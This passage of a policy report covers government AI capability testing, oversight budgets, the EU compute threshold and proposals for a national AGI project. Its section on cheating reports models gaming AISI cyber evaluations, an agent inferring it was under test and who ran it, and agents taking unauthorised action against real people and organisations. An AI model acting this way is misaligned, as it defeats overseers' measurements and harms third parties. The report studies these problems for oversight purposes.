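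AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

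AISI calls these findings a floor, because a larger budget or better tools could improve the models' performance. But the test was easier than AISI had intended, because a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network had automated defences but no security team, its software lacked recent updates, and AISI had switched off an important Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. The models can clearly do a great deal that GPT-5.6 Sol could not, but the test doesn't show how often they would succeed against a well-run company.

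### How the US centre compares American and Chinese models

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for skills that affect national security. The September order renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has published several evaluations of Chinese models. The first, of DeepSeek's models, also covered cost, security and censorship, according to CAISI.

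In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks suggested a gap of only about two months. CAISI's estimate is probably more reliable, because it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and two of them used non-public questions.

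CAISI combined the results with a method that psychologists use to mark exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI converts abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

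The method assumes that the same models will do better on every kind of task, which is not quite true. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics benchmark, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but on a private software test it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. A single lag figure of eight months does not show that difference, though a ministry could still use it to set a parity target measured in months.

The gap also varies by subject. For cyber skills alone, AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed like leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

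CAISI can test models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's, without the developer's permission. When CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 in July, its developer had not yet released the model's files, and the way the developer hosted the model limited them to a few cyber tests. They found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. They had switched off the safeguards of the US models in the comparison to measure those models' full ability, so the results can't be used to compare what ordinary users could get each model to do.

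The US centre may have become less open since then. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a rewritten press report, says that the centre has stopped publishing assessments, has no permanent head and has begun reporting informally to the White House. The centre is still doing some work. Its partner Scale AI, which supplies AI training data, has since released a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions to measure how much models help people with work that could be useful or dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

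### Voluntary review, the accord and a committee on AGI

On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing powerful models before release. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and other agencies 60 days to design the system, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

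A developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out using the system to license models or require approval, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes.

Outsiders can't tell how capable a model has to be to count as "covered". The assessment is classified, and agencies will share the results with developers only "as appropriate". WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, points out that the order sets no standard for the decision, so a developer would struggle to challenge it. According to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026), the White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework but did not publish the document or its metrics. The framework was still secret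 in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The government has good reasons to keep some details of its tests secret, since a public list of dangerous cyber tasks would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But it could publish the level that triggers a review without publishing the test questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs solely on trust in institutions.

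The White House accord of 29 September also relies on companies' cooperation. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. It is voluntary and has no legal force. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the launch to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures, but the government would not learn from that how capable the company's models are.

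Congress has explicitly told the Pentagon to follow progress towards AGI. The defence law for fiscal year 2026 requires it to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to study where AI is heading, including the technologies that might lead to AGI, and what rival countries are doing. The committee must also propose how the armed forces should adopt and control such systems. Its report to Congress is due in early 2027. The committee could recommend a capability target, but the law requires only analysis and policy proposals.

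### The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act uses training compute to decide which models need closer supervision. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

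For an ordinary language model, there is a simple way to estimate training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

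That is 3.6 times the threshold. The EU's own contest for an open model requires at least 400 billion parameters. If the winning model used all of them for every token, it would exceed the threshold after training on only about 4.2 trillion tokens.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If the same model used 40 billion parameters per token, its training would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, also falls below the threshold, at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the same formula. It was generally better than the original GPT-4, whose training probably took about six times as much compute.

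Training compute also leaves out the computing a model uses when it works on a problem. AISI found that raising the limit on this computing changes which tasks a model can solve. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in capability, depending on their data, their design and how long users let them run.

Compute has a big practical advantage over any test of capability because a developer can estimate it before training begins, while AISI can only test a model that already exists. Compute is also harder to fake than a benchmark score, and a regulator can count it without an agreed definition of intelligence.

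The EU AI Act seems to treat its training-compute threshold as a rough filter. A developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a smaller model or change the threshold. The legal standard is "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This resembles a parity target, except that a company that reaches it takes on extra duties instead of receiving a prize.

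### The OECD indicators and the International AI Safety Report

The OECD's indicators compare AI with people across a much wider range of abilities. They cover nine areas: language, social interaction, problem-solving, creativity, critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, handling objects, and robotics. Each area is rated from 1 to 5, where 5 means roughly that AI can match the full range of human ability. When the OECD published a trial version in June 2025, its experts put existing systems at level 2 or 3 in every area.

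The OECD designed the indicators to help governments plan for changes in education and work, and ministers can understand the levels without knowing about benchmarks. The levels are much less useful for detecting a change within a year, because experts have to review the evidence for each area and a model can improve a great deal without moving up a level. The 2025 ratings used evidence from 2024, so they were out of date almost immediately.

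The International AI Safety Report reviews published research on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how well safeguards work, but does no testing of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the group of more than 100 experts who carry out the review. They set out where they disagree and make no policy recommendations. AISI coordinated the interim report of May 2024, and the second full edition came out in February 2026.

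This restraint makes it easier for governments with very different policies to accept the same evidence. It also lets a government endorse the whole report without changing anything.

### Registration, assessment and early warning in China

China's Five-Year Plan says more about controlling AI risks than about reaching AGI. It calls for risk management throughout an AI system's life, with "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response" (aisafetychina's translation). The wording closely follows Xi Jinping's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025. The plan names only data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy as dangers, so officials could carry it out without testing whether a model can attack a network.

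The plan also calls for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments, which China already requires. Since August 2023, companies have had to register and assess generative AI services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the public. Under the technical standard for these assessments, for example, a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions and refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse.

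These numbers measure what a model will write, and many of the forbidden topics are political. A weak model can pass and a very capable one can fail, depending on which questions they refuse. The assessment is compulsory, unlike AISI's tests, but it provides little evidence about whether a model is close to AGI.

China's national AI Safety Governance Framework covers more of the dangers that worry AISI. Its second version, from September 2025, includes loss of human control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. It is guidance for companies and regulators, and it sets no test result at which a developer should stop.

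Much of the testing for these risks takes place in research institutes. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework in July 2025 with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models for skills such as hacking, persuasion and copying themselves. None crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion. Those models are now well behind the frontier. China also has a network of institutes that represents it in international discussions of AI safety, but no single public body with AISI's role.

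Some Chinese officials and advisers want to go further. aisafetychina reports that Miao Wei, a former industry minister, has proposed an emergency system across several departments, with regular drills. China's main planning agency wants faster work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI risks. Neither has said publicly what a model would have to do to trigger an emergency response.

### Cheating and recognising the test

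AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer without carrying out the attack will look more capable than it is. Researchers can catch some of this cheating by reading the model's logs, but a long agent run can produce far more text than anyone has time to read.

Models might also deliberately do worse on tests. In April, AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in an isolated part of its research platform. The agent worked out that it was at AISI, inferred the identity of one of the people running it and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. The experiment doesn't show that the agent would hide its abilities, but an agent that can infer who is running it could behave differently during a government test, and the test would then understate the danger.

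A capability test can cause harm. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an attack through other people's software. It has since tightened its security, and it ran Zero Energy with the internet switched off. Testing offline is much safer but less realistic, because in a real attack the model could look up a new vulnerability or download a tool.

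### What officials do with a warning

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that current trends may plausibly lead to AGI in the coming years. The British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* nevertheless says that the report was not meant to make policy recommendations. Keeping measurement separate from policy protects the researchers from pressure to produce convenient results. It also means that someone else has to decide how to respond to the results.

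After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and to review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier. It also warned that open models with similar skills would probably appear during 2027. This advice is useful, and few organisations would have received it so early without AISI's tests. But Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, acknowledged that the recommended measures were not new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The possible victims have to do most of the work, and the result did not oblige OpenAI to do anything.

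Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, has told companies not to release systems whose risks they can't adequately control, and said the government will legislate "wherever necessary". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised his announcement for containing no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

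A government could decide in advance how it will respond to a particular test result. For example, it could require ministers to rule on a model's release within 30 days if the model takes over a hardened network in more than half of its runs. But AISI depends on developers sharing their models voluntarily. If a bad result could delay a product worth billions, a developer would have a strong reason to stop sharing its models before release. A government that wants test results to trigger action will therefore probably also have to make access compulsory.

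A bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in November would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. MeriTalk reports that developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations to release a model, but could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline. The bill will lapse in early January, when the current Congress ends, unless Congress passes it first.

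## How is public money divided between building AI and overseeing it?

Where official figures allow a comparison, governments spend several times as much on building AI as on overseeing it. The UK publishes the clearest figures. Its 2026–27 budget allocates roughly £4 to computing power and AI companies for every £1 to safety research and testing, though equally reasonable assumptions give ratios from 2:1 to 6:1.

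### The British ratio, step by step

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) provides most of the public money for both building and overseeing AI. In the budget it put to Parliament in May, DSIT (2026) gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) £60 million. It gave UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, £240 million for "large-scale compute", and set aside £49.8 million for the Sovereign AI unit to invest in companies.

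ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme also belongs on the oversight side. If ARIA spends the money evenly over four years, that adds about £15 million a year. The calculation is then:

building = 240 + 49.8 = £289.8 million

overseeing = 60 + 14.75 = £74.75 million

ratio = 289.8 / 74.75 ≈ 3.9

Oversight therefore gets about 20% of the combined total. This assumes that all of the large-scale compute is for AI, although DSIT does not give AI's share and other scientists also use supercomputers. It also assumes that AISI's grants come out of its £60 million. Those grants include its contribution to the Alignment Project, which AISI and its partners launched in 2025 with £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. AISI also has a £5 million Challenge Fund with awards of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security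 research*.

The spending counted as building AI is probably incomplete. DSIT attributes most of a £150.3 million rise in another of its budgets to Sovereign AI and the AI Research Resource, but does not separate the two. University research on AI is also missing. In a government release that UKPOL reposted, UKRI put its direct funding for AI at £1.6 billion over four years, or £400 million a year. That figure may already include some of the compute, so the last row of the table uses it instead of the compute budget.

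| Assumption | Building | Overseeing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All large-scale compute is for AI | £289.8 million | £74.75 million | 3.9 |
| Half of it is for AI | £169.8 million | £74.75 million | 2.3 |
| UKRI's direct AI funding replaces the compute budget | £449.8 million | £74.75 million | 6.0 |

Officials have described the same £2 billion in two ways. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, it pays for the whole AI Opportunities Action Plan, including £240 million for AISI, which would be 12% of the total. According to a progress report on the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the £2 billion is for expanding computing capacity, so AISI's money would presumably be extra.

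### A flat budget, then a large increase

The government did not originally plan for AISI to grow. DSIT (2025) allotted it £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million a year for the next four years, enough "to maintain current operations". ARIA's budget was to rise from £220 million to £400 million over the same four years.

In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI without specifying the period it would cover. If the money were spread evenly over the three years from April 2027, AISI's budget would rise to £100 million a year.

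The announcement was part of a package of more than £700 million. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the industry association techUK, counts over £415 million of this as "AI security". Most of that £415 million is for using AI to protect the country, for example by detecting dangerous pathogens or finding weaknesses in computer networks. This work may be well worth funding, but it doesn't show whether a new model is safe. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget includes a £40 million unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, which could more reasonably be counted as oversight.

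### The United States, the EU and China

CAISI, the US counterpart of AISI, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press report *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (WSOC-TV, 2026). The Genesis Mission's first large call for proposals offered 29 times as much, and the $5 billion that the White House announced in July is 500 times as much. Neither ratio is a fair comparison, because the Genesis money covers several years, comes partly from existing budgets, and supports uses of AI such as the search for battery materials, which is different from building frontier models. CAISI's budget also leaves out safety grants, which the National Science Foundation mixes in with its other research.

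The Trump administration has asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027 (NIST, 2026). The same request would cut the budget of NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, by 55% overall, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

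Some House members want to give CAISI much more money. A bipartisan draft bill would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Regulation News*, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compares the cost of properly funding the centre to that of one F-35A fighter jet. It also suggests faster sources of money, such as moving funds within NIST or drawing on a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses.

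In the EU, the AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It is part of a Commission department, so its staff costs are mixed in with the Commission's other administrative spending. The office has said it employs more than 125 people. If each costs €150,000 a year, the total is about €19 million. The gigafactories would get €200 million a year if the EU spreads its firm commitment of €1 billion over five years. Many of the office's staff promote AI research and adoption, so the amount for oversight is less than €19 million.

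There is no published total for China's public spending on AI safety. The Shanghai AI Laboratory both builds models and tests them for dangers, and its public reports don't show how it divides its money between the two. There are also no published figures for the safety share of national research grants, or for the cost of the officials who register and assess AI services, whose work includes political censorship. The total for building AI is unreliable, so any ratio of safety spending to development spending in China would be a guess.

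### Why these ratios mislead

A low share for oversight may be reasonable, because computing costs far more than staff. The Isambard-AI supercomputer cost nearly four times AISI's annual budget. A few hundred good researchers can test many models with £60 million, while a laboratory trying to train a frontier model could spend all of it on chips without producing one. AISI's researchers can also use public computers whose cost the ratio includes as spending on building AI.

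Some research helps with both building AI and overseeing it. Training a model with people's ratings of its answers began partly as a way to make AI follow human intentions, and it also helped turn language models into popular products. A 2017 grant for that work could have counted as either kind of spending. Research on why models make mistakes is also hard to classify, because a developer can use the results to make a model safer or more capable.

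Companies also pay for much of the safety work themselves. Developers test their own models, and a law can make them do more without adding much to a public budget. For Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models, while the government is putting in £100 million. The credits presumably cost the companies less than their stated value. Regulators can also charge fees. DSIT expects about £121 million in 2026–27 from fees that the Information Commissioner's Office collects for enforcing data protection law, twice what DSIT gave AISI in May.

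The ratio of spending on building AI to spending on overseeing it is more useful for following one country over time than for comparing countries. If the UK calculates it the same way every year, a large change will probably reflect a real shift in spending, even if nobody agrees on what the ratio should be.

### Should safety get a fixed share?

The best-known proposal is to spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety. Chinese and Western AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, asked leading developers to do this when they met at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023. They also asked governments to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues repeated the demand for a third in *Science* in 2024, addressing it to both companies and public funders.

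In the UK, a third of the combined total would be about £122 million, £47 million more than the country budgeted in May. The UK could easily afford the increase. In the United States, even if the $293 million Genesis call were the only money for building AI, a one-third share for oversight would be about $147 million, nearly 15 times what CAISI gets.

A fixed share would give safety researchers some protection from changes in political mood. AISI's budget fell by 13% in May, and five months later the government announced extra money worth twice its annual budget. Such swings make it hard for an institute to hire experts for long projects. Public funding also makes economic sense because a company pays the full cost of its safety research while much of the benefit goes to everyone else. AISI warned the prime minister in a November letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations"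 and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

From 1990, the US funders of the Human Genome Project set aside 3% to 5% of their budgets for ethical, legal and social questions, a precedent for reserving a share of AI funding for oversight. The money created a field of research that had hardly existed, but critics complained that it produced many academic papers and had little influence on policy.

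A required share for safety is also easy to game. A ministry that had to spend a third on safety could call its cyber defences "AI security" and reach the target without funding any extra model tests. OpenAI's experience suggests that even a clear promise needs an outside auditor. In 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI, and Fortune reported in 2024 that the team responsible for this research never received it.

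A bigger problem is that public spending on AI is a poor guide to how much oversight a country needs, because the models that worry AISI mostly come from private companies. If AISI received a fixed share of public AI spending and the British government cancelled a supercomputer, AISI's budget would fall even if OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing more powerful models. It would make more sense to base AISI's budget on the number of models that need testing and the cost of testing each one properly, and to guarantee it for several years.

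### How the Atomic Energy Commission came apart

More money for oversight may not help much if the same body also has to promote the technology. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the classic case. In 1954 Congress told the AEC, which already made nuclear weapons, to promote commercial nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. In 1961 the AEC gave its regulatory staff a separate chain of command, but the same commissioners still supervised both sides.

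Safety research stayed with the division that developed reactors. Its director, Milton Shaw, was most interested in the fast breeder, a future type of reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. Power companies were meanwhile building large water-cooled reactors, which depended on emergency systems to flood the core with water if a pipe broke. In small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water failed to reach the core. In 1972 the AEC began public hearings on the problem, and scientists from its own laboratories testified that they doubted its safety rules. In 1973 the AEC's chair, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw's division, and he resigned.

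By then few people outside the industry trusted the AEC to judge its own technology. President Ford signed a law in October 1974 that abolished it. In January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection, while a separate agency took over energy research and weapons. Congress split the AEC partly because of its conflict of interest. After the 1973 oil embargo, Congress also wanted one agency to develop every kind of energy, and such an agency could hardly be a neutral judge of nuclear power.

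The split didn't immediately change attitudes, partly because many of the NRC's staff came from the AEC. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional outlook still influenced their work. Supporters of nuclear power now make the opposite complaint, that a body responsible only for safety has little to lose by delaying a reactor. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy.

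### AI bodies with two jobs

CAISI has a similar pair of jobs. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the former AI Safety Institute would become a "pro-innovation, pro-science" centre. According to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the department also wanted it to be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. In March, NIST (2026) gave the centre five focus areas, two of which are about increasing the adoption of American AI at home and abroad. NIST justified the increase to $28 million partly by citing "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The centre could therefore come under pressure if it found a serious fault in a leading American model.

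Britain puts the two jobs in one department. DSIT runs AISI and invests in AI companies through Sovereign AI, so one part of the department could find that another part's investment is unsafe. Only one of the 13 measures DSIT uses to judge its own performance mentions AI, and it tracks how many businesses adopt it. The prime minister announced a new cabinet committee on AI in November to unlock AI's opportunities while managing it safely, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. It is normal for a cabinet to weigh both, since someone has to make the final decision, but ministers need to hear the evidence before anyone softens it to suit the growth strategy.

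The conflict is milder than the AEC's, because neither CAISI nor AISI licenses models. Their influence comes from what they find and whether they publish it.

### The case for staying close to the builders

Many evaluators would reply that they can't do their job at a distance from developers. DSIT reports that AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, and AISI depends on developers' goodwill for early access. Developers also know a great deal about their models that an outsider might take months to work out. People who can find a dangerous ability are often people a frontier laboratory would hire, and a government that refused to employ anyone with links to the industry would have few good candidates.

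This is a strong argument against simply copying the 1975 split. The NRC could demand documents, inspect reactors and refuse licences, so it did not need the industry's goodwill. An AI institute that became independent without similar powers might have access only to public reports.

Close ties between regulators and companies can also weaken oversight. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' employees do part of the work of certifying aircraft, because they know the designs best. After two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, congressional investigators found that this arrangement had created conflicts of interest and that the agency had supervised Boeing poorly.

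Evaluators can work closely with developers without depending on them or on a ministry that promotes AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still pays for research at national laboratories that also develop reactors, but it chooses the questions and makes the licensing decisions itself. A government could similarly give its AI institute a legal right to test models, a multi-year budget and control over what it publishes, while the institute's researchers continue to work alongside the companies' engineers.

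## Should a government make AGI a national goal?

In November 2024 an advisory body to the US Congress proposed a crash programme to build AGI before China does. Two years later Congress has not created one, and some lawmakers would rather ban the most capable AI. There are good arguments for increasing public funding, security and control in AI development, but a government could do most of this without entering a race to AGI.

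### The Commission's first recommendation

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is an advisory body that Congress set up in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) makes 32 recommendations, the first of which is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report, though they voted on the whole document.

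The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, which "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". This definition combines two levels of capability, since the second half describes superintelligence. The Commission also gave no test, date or sum of money, so its goal fails the four-part test for a capability target.

It was more specific about powers, asking Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the system that lets the government put its orders ahead of everyone else's. In Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, the policy analyst Dean Ball explains that this would not let the government seize private property, but the government would be first in line for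 every chip Nvidia sells, time in existing data centres and scarce parts such as electrical transformers.

The Commission offered very little evidence for a proposal of this size. Ball found that the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" seemed to appear nowhere else in the report's nearly 800 pages, although one chapter compares American and Chinese technology in detail. He suspected that some commissioners had added the idea late to see how people would react. Overall, the report judged the two countries to be "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology, as quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*.

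Commissioners later gave their reasons. Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", according to ThePrint. But Kyle Chan told Congress the opposite in April 2026, in testimony published as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the US should always assume China might surprise it. His argument is a reason to prepare for bad news, but it would apply whatever China was doing.

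Congress has since told the Pentagon to study AGI, and the Genesis Mission, a scientific research programme, has adopted the comparison with the Manhattan Project. The Commission seems to have turned to other priorities. Its 2025 report called for a national effort on quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). Kuiken and Randall Schriver, who defended the AGI proposal together in 2025, now lead the Commission, and they presented USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) in November. The AI proposals that Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes are security checks on Chinese open models and tighter conditions on chip exports. The article does not mention an AGI programme.

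### Manhattan, Apollo or CERN?

People who want a large public project usually compare it to the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme or CERN. The table shows what each model would probably mean for AI, although the law creating the project could change any of this.

| | Crash project | Apollo-style programme | CERN for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the models | The government, or companies under contract to it | Mostly companies and universities, with some public models | The member states together |
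| Who has access | Officials and contractors with security clearance | The public, with limits on dangerous abilities | Researchers from member states |
| Security needed | Protection against foreign intelligence services | Strong protection for the best models, openness elsewhere | As strong as a crash project if the models are at the frontier |
| Who can stop the work | The president, or Congress by withholding money | Congress, through yearly budgets | A council of member states |

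The Commission's version does not specify who would own the project. Kuiken said the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. Ball asked who would lead the project, whether the top companies would have to merge, and who would choose between their technical approaches. He also asked whether the companies' many foreign employees could take part, and whether the military would ever release the result.

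The original Manhattan Project suggests that scientists may not stop a national project when their reason for joining it disappears. Its scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany would not, but only one of them, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for that reason. The project continued because it had money, was already well under way, and had a new use for the bomb.

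*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways to make such a project easier to stop. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal authority to block the training of a new model. Either the leadership or the technical staff could call an emergency pause, and the project would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage. Staff would have to report certain model abilities well before those abilities became dangerous enough to require a pause. Warnings would go through a channel like the one US intelligence agencies set up in 1959, which within a year cut the time urgent news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. These are good rules, but a president who believed that China was a month behind would be under great pressure to overrule the board.

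Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, prefer Apollo as a model. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), they argue that secret military development would destroy public trust in AI, and that AGI would be useful in too many fields to resemble a bomb. Their programme would be civilian and largely open. It would fund AI education, medical and teaching applications, research into neglected methods, safety work, data collection and power stations, and would help small businesses adopt AI. Each of these may be worthwhile, but together they are an economic strategy, without the single, checkable goal that Apollo had.

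A "CERN for AI" would spread the cost and control among several countries. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the organization to publish its results or otherwise make them available. Publication works for particle physics because nobody can do much harm with a measurement of the Higgs boson. But once a laboratory publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, anyone with enough computers can run the model and remove its safeguards. A CERN for AI that worked on the most advanced models would probably have to keep its best results secret, and it would have to trust staff from every member state with them. Its governing council could also be slow to act in an emergency, and the country that hosted the computers would have more power than its vote gave it.

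### What could a crash project buy?

The best-known public estimate, from Berg and Ho's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Epoch AI, 2025), is that a US project could train a model with about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, and Berg and Ho would otherwise expect a training run of that size roughly two years later.

They began with money. At its peak the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today, and NASA took 0.8% at the height of Apollo, or $244 billion. (Chessen and Martell put Apollo at only 0.4%, perhaps because NASA had other programmes.) Berg and Ho assumed three years of spending at the higher rate, with a fifth of the money going on things other than hardware and each dollar buying 30% more computing every year:

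244 billion × 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) ≈ $779 billion of hardware, at the first year's value for money

At 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second for each dollar, this hardware could perform about 1.7 × 10^22 operations per second. Berg and Ho then assumed that a training run would last 100 days, use 40% of the chips' theoretical speed, and double that speed by working at lower precision:

1.7 × 10^22 × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

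They also made a second estimate by projecting Nvidia's sales and assuming that the project took over nearly all the AI chips in the United States. This gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s and about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The EU's largest gigafactories are supposed to reach 100,000 H100 equivalents each, so the American project would have as much computing power as 270 of them. It would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average.

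Berg and Ho list several reasons why this could be too optimistic. A government might start such a project because of a crisis over Taiwan, which would also cut off the supply of chips. Developers also have to run smaller experiments before a very large training run, and money can't speed up those experiments much. No project has started, so the end of 2027 is no longer realistic anyway.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reported that companies' capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year. A project on the scale of Apollo would spend about a quarter of that, so its main advantage would be the power to gather chips in one place. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Pooling American chips would take them away from their other users, but Berg and Ho estimated that it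 would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year, even without extra spending.

### The case for an explicit goal

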